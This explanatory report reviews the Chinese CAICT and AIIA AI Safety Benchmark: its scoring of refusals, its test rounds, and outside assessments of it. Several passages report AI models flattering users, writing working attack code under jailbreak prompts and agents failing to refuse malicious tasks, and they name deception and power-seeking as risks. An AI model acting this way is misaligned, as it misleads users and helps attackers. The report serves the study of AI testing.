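# How governance reviewers have judged the CAICT and AIIA AI Safety Benchmark

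## What the benchmark is and who has reviewed it

The AI Safety Benchmark is a Chinese programme for testing large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), runs it with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), a group of companies and research institutions that CAICT leads. They put test questions to a group of models, grade the answers and publish scores. The first results came out in April 2024, and the latest known round dates from November 2026.

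Much of the foreign interest in the programme dates from late 2023, when the UK and the US each set up an AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that tests advanced AI. China had no such institute at the time, so analysts abroad looked for Chinese bodies that did comparable work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, searched for them systematically in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), which is also the fullest English account of how the benchmark began.

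### The institutions

CAICT has close ties to the government. According to the IAPS study, its experts often publish articles that explain the ministry's view of current issues, and they contribute to policy and legislation. Some of its former leaders have become government officials, as the Beijing organisation Concordia AI notes in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). CAICT has evaluated other organisations' AI systems since 2018, but the earlier tests seem mostly to have measured usefulness, such as the quality of machine translation.

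The IAPS study cites a 2021 count of more than 500 AIIA members, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. Four central government departments oversee the alliance. CAICT acts as its secretariat, and Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, according to the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss (2025). CAICT therefore manages the alliance it partnered with on the benchmark.

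The benchmark belongs to AIIA's Safety and Security Governance Committee, which the alliance announced in September 2023, about seven months before the first results. In its report, Concordia AI credits the committee with publishing the benchmark, while IAPS describes it as a joint product of the committee and CAICT. The committee has also worked on a safety standard for coding models and a framework for managing AI risk.

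Two other programmes are easy to confuse with this one. The first is Fangsheng, CAICT's general evaluation platform, which covers capabilities and product maturity as well as safety. CAICT first published the AI Safety Benchmark separately and later made it part of Fangsheng. Figures for CAICT's testing as a whole, such as the 60-odd models it had evaluated by March 2024, predate the benchmark's first results and are a poor measure of how widely the benchmark has been used. The second programme belongs to China's national industrial information security centre, and comments on it do not apply to CAICT's benchmark. The centre began building its own safety benchmark in July 2026, according to *国家工业信息安全中心启动大模型安全测评基准建设*, from the technology site ITBear (2026). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, appears to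 cover the same project.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI defines AI safety as protection against the broad harm that AI systems could cause through accidents or misuse, and AI security as protection of the systems themselves from being attacked or compromised. In official Chinese usage, *anquan* also covers the protection of information and of the state. For example, an article on AI by an engineer at a Central Military Commission body discussed political, military, cyber and economic security together and also mentioned loss of control over AI.

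The benchmark uses "safety" in a wide sense. Its English name includes "Safety", but IAPS translates the Chinese title as a "safety/security" test, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the same term. The original version had a heading for "content security" (*neirong anquan*), which means keeping a model's output free of material that is illegal, politically forbidden or judged harmful in China.

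To the people who built the benchmark, a question that tests whether a chatbot will write a politically sensitive text is plainly a matter of *anquan*. A reader who comes to it from the British or American institutes may see a check on compliance with censorship, with no bearing on AI safety. They can agree on the facts about such questions and still disagree about whether a benchmark full of them is a safety benchmark. "Controllable", which often appears with *anquan* in Chinese policy documents, raises a similar problem. IAPS points out that Chinese policymakers often seem to use it to mean the state's sovereign control over AI rather than a system's technical reliability.

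### The first round

CAICT released the first results on 10 April 2024. They covered eight models, of which seven were Chinese (Qwen1.5, 360gpt-pro, ChatGLM3, BaiChuan, Sensechat-32K, AquilaChat2 and InternLM) and one was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. The models ranged from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the round compared models of very unequal strength.

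The questions came from a bank that IAPS puts at 400,000 Chinese-language items, including text, images and video. The first round used 7,343 questions, less than 2 percent of that total. They fell into 12 categories, including gender bias, personal information, violent content, dangerous chemicals and "anti-human tendencies".

For scoring purposes a model can do one of three things with a question. It can answer accurately and appropriately, it can refuse, or it can give an answer that fails the standard. CAICT turned these outcomes into two scores:

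- Responsibility Score = the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately.
- Safety Score = the share of questions that the model either answers accurately and appropriately or refuses to answer.

In an invented example, a model answers 70 of 100 questions well, refuses 20 and answers 10 badly. Its Responsibility Score is 70 and its Safety Score is 70 + 20 = 90. A model that refused all 100 questions would score 0 for responsibility and 100 for safety. A model that answered 90 well and 10 badly would score 90 on both.

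The Safety Score counts every response that isn't a bad answer, so a refusal raises it as much as a correct reply. The first and third invented models therefore get the same Safety Score, although the third is far more useful. The Responsibility Score counts only good answers, so a refusal lowers it as much as a harmful reply. Neither score means much alone, but together they show how often a model refuses and how often it answers badly. Subtracting the Responsibility Score from the Safety Score gives the percentage of refusals (20 in the first example), and subtracting the Safety Score from 100 gives the percentage of bad answers.

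Under the definitions IAPS reports, a plain "no" earns nothing towards responsibility if graders count it as a refusal, even when refusing is right, as with a request for instructions to make a dangerous chemical. To get the point, the model has to say something appropriate, perhaps by explaining the danger. Both scores are also simple shares of questions, so a biased remark and a usable recipe for a toxic substance would each count as one bad answer. A high score therefore does not by itself rule out a rare but serious failure.

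CAICT published the scores in anonymized form, without attributing them to named models.

### Later rounds

CAICT has kept testing since April 2024, in principle every quarter, but it has changed what it tests from round to round. Scores from different dates therefore cannot show whether Chinese models are getting safer.

- 30 July 2024: results for the second quarter of 2024.
- 16 August 2024: a call for models to join the third-quarter round. The test plan now included attack methods such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards.
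- Fourth quarter of 2024: nine multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and seven language models, tested against attacks of this kind, as Ding (2025) reports in *ChinAI #315*.
- 8 May 2025: results for the first quarter of 2025, on hallucination only, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.
- July 2025: risk ratings for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. CAICT rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk, and published the full results on 24 November, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* (2025).
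- 10 February 2026: release of version 2.0, which adds frontier risks, the severe risks that come with the most capable models. Results for the first quarter of 2026 dealt with agents that carry out tasks on a user's own device, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) recounts.
- June and July 2026: a batch of tests for which companies could register, with certificates and published results to follow, according to Ding (2026), in *ChinAI #351*. No results from this batch have come to light as of early December 2026.
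- 5 November 2026: results for the third quarter of 2026, on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear.

The 26 models in the November round gave in to the user 9.4 percent of the time on average, and the worst did so 25.5 percent of the time, according to CAICT figures in TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). Fourteen models were above 10 percent, eleven were below 5 percent, and only one was in between, so the average describes almost none of them. Results were less divided in the 2025 hallucination tests. All fifteen models in a CAICT report that Ding (2026) discusses in *ChinAI #343* had hallucination rates above 10 percent.

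### The reviewers

Outside writing about the benchmark is thin, and most of it comes from two sources, Jeffrey Ding and Concordia AI.

Ding is an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University. His newsletter, ChinAI, translates and comments on Chinese writing about AI. He devoted *ChinAI #261* (2024) to the benchmark's first results within days of their release, and has returned to the benchmark at least three times since. One of those issues compares it with two other Chinese safety benchmarks, a comparison no other reviewer here makes. The passages are short, usually a paragraph or a few bullet points in an issue on a broader topic, but they discuss this benchmark by name.

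Ng (2024), a staff member at Concordia AI, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Concordia AI publishes a regular survey of the field and a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Its 107-slide survey of May 2024 gives the benchmark one bullet point. The longest treatment is a section of a few paragraphs on version 2.0 in issue #26 of the newsletter. The organization has worked with the testers, collecting examples of good practice with CAICT through AIIA's safety committee (2024). It also runs its own tests and publishes results from its risk monitoring platform in the newsletter.

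IAPS has written four mostly descriptive paragraphs on the benchmark, with long footnotes, in a study of about a dozen Chinese institutions. It judges CAICT to be a promising counterpart for foreign safety institutes on evaluations. It bases that judgment on all of CAICT's work, including its policy papers and its collection of industry practices, so quoting it as praise for the benchmark would overstate what IAPS concluded.

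Two publications from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, help place the benchmark within Chinese policy, though neither is about the benchmark itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents China's safety work to the world and includes CAICT as a member. A later commentary (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) discusses the second version of a government framework for AI safety.

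Most Chinese commentary that names the benchmark comes from the people who make it. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI research institute, presented it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, according to Concordia AI's account of its forum there (2024). Chinese news sites tend to repeat CAICT's figures without comment. Scholars in China do discuss the wider system of oversight. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, has said that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), in an interview that Ding summarises in *ChinAI #351*. That remark concerns Chinese regulation in general and does not assess CAICT's benchmark.

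## The case for the benchmark: regular testing with state backing

The favourable view is based on CAICT's regular testing and its place within a ministry. Developers release new models so often that safety scores from a single round soon apply to models few people still use. A useful tester therefore has to keep testing, which takes money, staff and companies willing to take part. CAICT is better placed than most to have these because it is a ministry think tank and also manages the industry's alliance. No reviewer makes this whole argument, but Ding makes the point about regular testing, and the IAPS and Carnegie studies are relevant to the point about state backing.

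### Which benchmarks kept going

For *ChinAI #315* in mid-2025, Ding checked whether the makers of three Chinese safety benchmarks that he considered important had maintained them. He looked through websites, code pages and published results for the latest sign of activity.

| Benchmark | Makers | Launch | Latest update Ding found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group | September 2023 | January 2024 |
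| Flames | Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University | November 2023 | 11 December 2023 |
| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT and AIIA | April 2024 | 8 May 2025 |

SuperCLUE's lapse is the more surprising of the two, because the group was posting updates to its other benchmarks at least weekly. It had posted nothing on its website about the safety benchmark since the launch. The January 2024 date comes from the project's code page, where the group had added a new batch of models. Flames, which tests whether a model's answers in Chinese fit human values, had stopped being updated about a month after its release, and its public leaderboard still showed the results from that time.

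According to Ding, CAICT was publishing new results every quarter. He called its benchmark "the clear standout in terms of regular updates", comparing it with two projects that had more or less stopped. He also complained that the benchmark's scope was shrinking, a remark he later corrected. He repeated the judgment about regular updates in early 2026, in *ChinAI #343*, and again in *ChinAI #351*, where he gave as a reason that CAICT works with AIIA to get companies to take part.

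Access to companies probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the IAPS study, reports that Shanghai AI Lab leads a working group on safety evaluation whose members include Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba's cloud business. Shanghai AI Lab is also one of the makers of Flames, which lapsed anyway. CAICT's standing duty to the ministry may matter as much as the alliance does, though no reviewer has looked into how CAICT pays for the work or who decides whether it continues.

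Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh a word and allowed that he might have missed something. SuperCLUE, for instance, had published a separate security benchmark in December 2024 with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. He also pointed out that developers can sometimes run a benchmark on their own models without help from its makers. A test that anyone can download may be widely used even if its web page is not updated, so the dates in the table are a better measure of the makers' effort than of the test's use.

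The later record is also less regular than "every quarter" suggests. Concordia AI points out in *AI Safety in China #26* that the results published in 2025 covered only two subjects. The known results from 2026 leave a gap in the middle of the year. Even so, Ding's verdict on persistence holds up, because 31 months separate the first results from the latest. When he checked, the equivalent span was about four months for SuperCLUE-Safety and one month for Flames.

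### What state backing adds

IAPS considered CAICT when it asked whom the British and American safety institutes should talk to in China. It looked for Chinese bodies that did any of the same work as those institutes: technical research (including tests of advanced models), helping to set standards, and organising cooperation at home and abroad.

IAPS searched a fixed set of English-language sources, including Concordia AI's publications and a series on Chinese AI rules by Matt Sheehan of Carnegie. It also ran Chinese queries on Google and Sogou, a Chinese search engine, pairing "AI safety" with words for testing, standards and international cooperation, then repeated the queries on government websites. To qualify, an institution had to perform at least one of the functions and be part of the government or closely linked to it. If such work was a sideline for the institution, IAPS wanted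 more than one sign of it, such as several publications.

IAPS judged five institutions most promising. It found CAICT active in all three functions but recommended it only for evaluations, as it did Shanghai AI Lab and no other body. Its reasons included the safety tests in CAICT's Fangsheng platform, to which the benchmark belongs, and CAICT's influence over companies through AIIA. It also noted that CAICT's policy papers discuss the loss of human control over AI. In one report, CAICT called the hidden safety risks of AI a "sword of Damocles" and named support for regulators as one of Fangsheng's four main purposes, which makes the platform attractive to someone who wants test results to reach the government.

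IAPS selected organizations for their government links and visible activity, and did not grade their tests. It also warned readers against treating its choices as blanket approval of cooperation. Its "promising" label therefore supports only the claim that CAICT is the right kind of body doing roughly the right kind of work.

If anything, CAICT's position became more important after China set up a counterpart to the British AI safety institute, because the new body does not test models. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris, and its representatives described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie paper of June 2025, found that it is a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China in talks abroad. It appeared to have no staff,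 research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 people.

Any testing therefore falls to the members. Singer and colleagues name CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence among several that have done "substantial work on AI safety evaluations", but add that the quality and nature of these evaluations is "sometimes unclear". Their main text doesn't name the AI Safety Benchmark, so applying either the praise or the doubt to it is an inference. In a later AI Frontiers article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the same three authors call the members' testing a promising signal and single out Shanghai AI Lab as their example.

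The second Carnegie piece, Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), gives the best policy argument for a programme like CAICT's, although it mentions neither CAICT nor the benchmark. Sheehan and Singer examined a government-backed framework that calls for an "AI safety assessment system". They concluded that China's policy community hopes to avoid burdensome new regulation by managing AI through technical standards and model tests, which it can revise quickly. That approach would depend heavily on the organisations doing the tests. Sheehan and Singer saw a growing number of organisations doing safety evaluations, but judged the science of measurement to be immature everywhere, including China, and put China behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

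Concordia AI is the only organisation in this group that praises the benchmark by name. It described version 2.0 as the most comprehensive overhaul yet and considered it significant that such a prominent state-backed tester had added frontier risks to its framework. In *AI Safety in China #24*, it said CAICT plays a "central role" in evaluations, standard-setting and corporate safety commitments. In March 2026, Wei Kai of CAICT became a vice-chair of the new AI safety group at TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards, so a weakness that CAICT finds in testing could in principle become a requirement in a national standard. Concordia AI gives no example of this happening.

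These endorsements are less independent than the number of organisations suggests. Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote the IAPS study and then co-wrote the Carnegie paper on CnAISDA with Scott Singer, who also co-wrote the second Carnegie piece. IAPS drew on Concordia AI's publications in its search. Ding cites the IAPS list and used Concordia AI's newsletter for background. Concordia AI has worked with CAICT. It would be fairer to count these endorsements as two separate checks, Ding's review of update dates and the IAPS search, than as four or five independent verdicts.

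State backing also doesn't make CAICT the state's only tester. In July 2026, Chen reported on a separate state-led benchmark meant to deal with data leaks and hallucinations, though CAICT had published hallucination results more than a year earlier. The new project may mean that officials want more testing or that the existing tests don't give them what they need, but the public record doesn't show which.

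### Whether testing changes models or releases

Regular rounds of testing show that CAICT can find models, test them and publish some results. The case for the benchmark would be stronger with evidence that it changed what developers did, such as retraining a model after a poor score or delaying a launch. No such example has come to light.

Any effect of the benchmark on developers would most likely show in the 2025 coding tests, because CAICT named the three companies involved and rated most of their models medium or high risk. When testers asked models to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted only 53.7 percent of the time. In its account of the tests, Concordia AI mentions no change to any model as a result. The tests could hardly have delayed a release, because the models were open-source and anyone could already download them. The full results came out about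 four months after the first ratings, which is a long time given how quickly developers replace their models.

A later CAICT finding is weak evidence that developers across the industry had not absorbed the lessons of the 2024 tests. In November 2025, about a year after its testers began to use jailbreaks and similar attacks, CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model released that year had shown a 200 percent rise in harmful output under "inducement attacks", as Ding notes in *ChinAI #351*. However, this is only one model, and its makers may not have taken part in the 2024 tests.

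China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, must review a generative AI product before a company can offer it to the public. IAPS thought that if anyone in China blocked a model on safety grounds, it would probably be this agency. CAICT belongs to a different part of the government and does not control releases, and no reviewer describes a rule under which a poor benchmark score would block one. The regulator could consider the results informally, but that would leave no public record.

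Companies might also act on their results in private. They publish few safety results, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports by way of Reuters. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and in only nine of those was the result available by launch. The count doesn't cover private tests, as the article points out, and it would miss anonymized scores like most of CAICT's, because nobody can match those to a model. It does show that published test results almost never accompany a Chinese release, more than two years after the benchmark began.

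The alliance's influence over its members is also hard to judge. AIIA persuaded 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, to sign safety commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek did not sign the slightly expanded version that CnAISDA presented in July 2025. The AI Frontiers article adds that no Chinese company had fulfilled the similar international commitments that a few of them had signed, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Getting companies to sign a document or enter a test is evidently easier than getting them to change what they do. Their commercial interest in a good score may be more effective, since it gives them a reason to fix problems before the test.

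The closest thing to a demonstrated effect comes from outside the benchmark. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents carry out tasks for their users, spread rapidly through China. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that researchers from CAICT and two universities disclosed a vulnerability in it and supplied a patch. Supporters of the benchmark would hope for its tests to lead to repairs in the same way, but this vulnerability was in agent software and was not found in a scheduled round of testing.

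Chinese developers sometimes hold models back or limit what they can do. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and new curbs on cyber offence in the Kimi models a month later. Crediting CAICT with either step would require a statement from the developer or CAICT that a test result had prompted it.

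## Does it test for catastrophic risks or mainly for forbidden content?

Until early 2026, CAICT tested mostly for unacceptable content, leaked information and factual errors. The main exception was a set of tests on whether coding models would help with cyberattacks. CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the benchmark in February 2026, but it has not reported results for these risks in any known round since. It is less clear how much some individual tests should count, and whether CAICT has good reasons for its priorities.

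### What the 2024 version covered

In May 2024, a month after the first results, Concordia AI wrote in *The State of AI Safety in China* that the benchmark focused more on content security and data security, but also tested two aspects of AI "consciousness": whether a model appealed for rights and whether it showed tendencies against humanity. On the same slide, it called the committee behind the benchmark the most active part of AIIA on frontier safety.

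IAPS set out the categories as they stood in August 2024 in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Social ethics | Bias and discrimination, mental health, physical health, public order and morality, insults and hatred, AI "consciousness" |
| Data security | Personal privacy, corporate confidentiality |
| "Bottom lines and red lines" (formerly "content security") | Politically sensitive content, illegal content |

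The jailbreaks and similar attacks that CAICT added that month vary how a question is asked without adding new subjects. They test how well a model's limits hold, whatever the subject of the question.

The description "mainly forbidden content" fits this framework better than it fits the first published round. Of that round's 12 question categories, three covered gender, ethnic and religious bias, and three covered personal data, company secrets and intellectual property. Another three covered pornography, violence, and public order and morality. The rest were psychological pressure, dangerous chemicals and anti-human tendencies. Most of these categories would be familiar to developers in any country. Political sensitivity had no category of its own, though IAPS warns that a Chinese state body may interpret public order and morality in its own way.

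Only the last two categories come close to catastrophic risk, and the chemicals questions only partly do. CAICT graded whether the model's answer was appropriate. A test of weapons risk also has to show whether the model could give people dangerous help they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

Other Chinese benchmarks had already gone further in testing for catastrophic risks. In the same survey, Concordia AI described Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench, which had more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware and critical infrastructure. Researchers at Tianjin University had built OpenEval, which tested for self-awareness and power-seeking. CAICT's emphasis was closer to that of a generative AI standard that TC260, the standards body, finalised in February 2024. It mentioned deception, self-replication and help with weapons as long-term risks but set no concrete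 measures for them, while its content rules had numerical pass marks.

### "Rights" or "power"

Reviewers differ on how to translate one of the two "consciousness" items. IAPS translates it as "appeals for rights", and Concordia AI reads it the same way. Ding calls it "Appeal for power" in *ChinAI #315*, without explaining the choice. The Chinese words for "rights" (权利) and "power" (权力) are both pronounced *quánlì*.

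The characters CAICT printed mean "rights". IAPS considered whether they were a misprint, because CAICT's chart of the categories contained two other obvious errors. The chart listed "input security" twice, where one should presumably have been "output security", and it used a character for explosives instead of an identically pronounced one for violence. IAPS still thought "rights" was most likely correct, because it found at least two Chinese legal texts that used the same phrase for AI systems asking humans to grant them rights.

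On the "rights" reading, the item probably measures how often a model produces text that asks for personhood or legal rights. IAPS could not tell what CAICT would conclude from such text. CAICT might treat it as evidence that the model has its own desires, or it might only worry that users would think so. That worry has little to do with catastrophe. On the "power" reading, the item would concern power-seeking, which is a system trying to gain influence or resources beyond what its task requires. Many safety researchers see that as a route to the loss of human control.

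CAICT would be grading text under either translation, so the choice between them is not very important. A model that says it wants power may be imitating science fiction in its training data, while another may deny wanting it but still take more access than it needs when working as an agent. Telling the two apart requires a test in which the model can act. The item is also missing from the 12 categories that IAPS lists, so CAICT may not have used it in the first round.

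IAPS still thought the two "consciousness" items might reflect concern about loss of control. CAICT's other writing supports that reading. In a November 2023 paper on governing large models, published before it had a serious test for loss of control, CAICT linked the danger to the difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do once it is trained.

### Whether the tests narrowed in 2025

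Ding made the best-known complaint about scope in mid-2025, when he contrasted the "relatively comprehensive" April 2024 version with the May 2025 round, which reported only on hallucination. He repeated the complaint in early 2026 in *ChinAI #343*, while translating a CAICT-linked report on AI safety. The hallucination tests were the only part of the benchmark he had found in the report by then.

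He withdrew the criticism in March 2026, writing in *ChinAI #351* that he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models and so had "wrongly determined" that the scope had shrunk.

The correction probably concedes too much. CAICT released its ratings of the coding models in July 2025, possibly after Ding first complained but before he repeated the complaint. Concordia AI knew about the coding tests and still concluded, in *AI Safety in China #26*, that the results published in 2025 were narrower than the 2024 framework. Those results covered two subjects rather than one, but the framework promised far more.

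The number of subjects is also a poor guide to how serious the tests were. The published results covered fewer subjects in 2025 than in 2024, but they came closer to catastrophic risk in one area, malicious code, which can do much more damage than most of the answers that CAICT graded in 2024.

A programme that tests a new subject each quarter will look narrow in any single quarter, but there is a case for this approach. Li Yangchun, deputy head of an institute at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, argued in September 2026 that testers should adjust the content, scope and scenarios of their tests as the technology changes. His remarks appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a news item on the state radio website, and concern China's general approach, not CAICT's benchmark. His argument supports CAICT's rotation only if the rotation eventually covers the gravest risks.

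### The coding-model tests

Nine of the 15 models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT tested for malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, and for misuse, such as producing malware. It then gave each model one of four grades but did not name the models behind most of the detailed results.

| Grade | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
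| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

The models did worst when people described in words what they wanted the code to do. According to Concordia AI's summary in *AI Safety in China #24*, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to get past the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. They were somewhat better at resisting requests to rewrite existing code for malicious ends. The models also made mistakes when explaining code, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse there.

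These tests are the best evidence that the benchmark goes beyond forbidden content. CAICT checked whether the code worked, which is harder and more useful than checking whether the reply was polite or legal. It also used non-experts, which makes the tests relevant to the concern that AI will let unskilled people carry out attacks that once took training. But Concordia AI mentions no comparison group working without a model, so the 32.7 percent can't be read as a measure of how much the models helped.

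Working code is also not enough for a successful attack. In late 2025, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences used PACEbench to test whether models could carry out attacks in a simulated network with several machines and real defences. The seven models they tested could exploit some simple weaknesses, but they did much worse in complex networks and never got past the defences. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results don't show how dangerous models are today. But PACEbench measures what an attacker could achieve with a model, while CAICT's coding tests measure only part of that.

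### CAICT's reasons

CAICT describes Chinese testing much as its reviewers do. In a safety report published on 24 November 2025, CAICT said that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use overlapping methods, but that foreign tests stress frontier risks and malicious intentions while Chinese tests stress compliance with the country's laws, policies and values. This comparison fits the broader argument of China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from that of Western researchers. The essay, from a research group that studies Chinese media, isn't about the benchmark itself.

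In one test in the report, CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers. They found that 6 percent of these passages touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". Foreign safety researchers also read such reasoning, but often to look for signs that a model is planning to deceive someone.

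CAICT discussed frontier risks in the report under the headings of self-awareness and resistance to alignment, the effort to make a model follow human intentions. It proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. Severe harms that are likely and already visible in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries rank as medium, because they are common but do relatively little damage. Loss of control over a future general AI ranks as "medium-low" because CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature, though it accepted that the harm would be very severe. CAICT still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

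This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget. Data leaks are hurting people now, and a test for a capability that no model yet has is hard to design and even harder to validate. Chinese companies must also obey Chinese law, so a ministry think tank has an obvious reason to check whether their models comply.

But the ranking places a possible catastrophe below a type of leak that CAICT itself regards as fairly minor. Even a small probability of a large enough harm can justify spending heavily on early warning. Estimating that probability also depends partly on tests, so a tester that waits for loss of control to become likely may lack the evidence to recognize when it has.

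CAICT's reasons also don't explain why the report left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People could misuse existing models for these weapons without a future general AI. Concordia AI found the omission surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed such risks. Three days after the report came out, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent".

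Official concern about loss of control has since become more explicit. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the guidance of the internet regulator, the standards body TC260 warned that AI was beginning to speed up its own development through self-improvement. It called for attention and vigilance over whether the pace and direction of this process would exceed human foresight and control. TC260 doesn't rank this risk against others, so the passage doesn't directly contradict CAICT, but it makes "low near-term likelihood" harder to defend as a settled official view.

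### Chinese criticism of narrow testing

Several Chinese officials and scholars have found gaps in the country's testing, but none is known to have criticised the AI Safety Benchmark by name. Their remarks are evidence about the system CAICT works in.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the data and technology centre of the internet regulator, made the most direct complaint. In the state radio item of September 2026, he said that China urgently needed experts to test regularly for polluted training data and backdoors hidden in open-source components, and to test the strength of safety guardrails. CAICT had been testing models against jailbreaks for about two years by then, so either Wang wanted more than CAICT was providing or he had other kinds of compliance test in mind. The gaps he named concern technical security, and he did not ask for tests of weapons risks or loss of control.

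Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, argued that China also lacks adequate means to assess the risks of open-source models, track their spread and watch for backdoors in foreign ones. They proposed a permanent centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would agree on common methods. They thought open-source models did not yet need urgent regulation, but that this could change quickly if capabilities jumped. CAICT's coding tests meet a small part of the need, since all 15 models tested were open-source.

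Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University, disagrees with CAICT's emphasis more than with its forecasts, and on his account the urgent omission is weapons misuse. In a December 2025 lecture, he said the threat of misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had already risen from low to medium, and that deception by models was becoming more prominent. He also expected truly autonomous general AI to take another 15 to 20 years, which is compatible with CAICT's view that loss of control is unlikely soon.

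### Version 2.0 and the results since

The original benchmark had three dimensions: content safety, adversarial safety (how well a model withstands attacks) and application safety. Version 2.0 added three more:

- Frontier safety covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains.
- Scenario safety covers the use of AI in particular sectors, such as energy, finance and transport.
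- The third addition covers agents and the platforms on which they run.

On paper, this answers most of the criticism of the 2024 version. CAICT added loss of control to its main safety benchmark less than three months after ranking it a medium-low priority. The two decisions are compatible because CAICT had also asked for monitoring and preparation, and including loss of control in the framework doesn't commit CAICT to testing for it by any particular date.

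Concordia AI welcomed the expansion but noted that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework, so it was unclear when CAICT would test the frontier and scenario risks systematically and publish the results. The examples Ding picked from the announcement included the safety of coding models and AI smartphones, the trustworthiness of development platforms, and a measure of how autonomously AI can write code. The last might help assess loss of control, depending on how CAICT measures it, but none of his examples tested for deception or help with weapons.

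In the first results under version 2.0, CAICT found that agents on users' own devices seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is a good argument for the new version, because a benchmark that graded only what the agents wrote would have missed this problem and passed many of them.

According to TMTPost, CAICT's sycophancy round in November 2026 tested whether models kept to the facts, their own judgment and proper principles. Six of the 26 models gave in to the user more than 15 percent of the time. TMTPost's report doesn't assign the test to the frontier dimension, and a model that flatters its user isn't necessarily concealing a plan, though sycophancy is a failure of honesty and could be classed near deception.

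No published results on weapons misuse, strategic deception or loss of control had been found by early December 2026, ten months after CAICT added these topics to the benchmark. CAICT may have run such tests privately, and it could have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker. Concordia AI expressed its reservation in spring 2026 and may have updated it in the new edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, released on 14 July. That edition predates the November round.

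Concordia AI already reports publicly and regularly on such risks, which shows that it can be done. In May 2026, its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that its risk monitoring platform showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI has an interest in showing that its own kind of test is needed, but it has published findings on a subject that CAICT has so far only listed as a heading.

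## Can outsiders check the results, and is the tester independent of industry?

Outsiders can check very little of what CAICT reports. It usually says which models it tested and how they performed as a group, but it seldom says which model got which score, and neither the full question bank nor the grading rules appear to be public. The evidence on independence is more mixed. CAICT grades the models itself rather than letting their developers do it, but it also works with some of the organisations whose models it grades.

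### What CAICT publishes and what it leaves out

According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT didn't say which of the eight models got which scores in the first round. Readers could see that one model refused more often than another, but not whether it was Llama 2 or Qwen, or whether the larger models did better.

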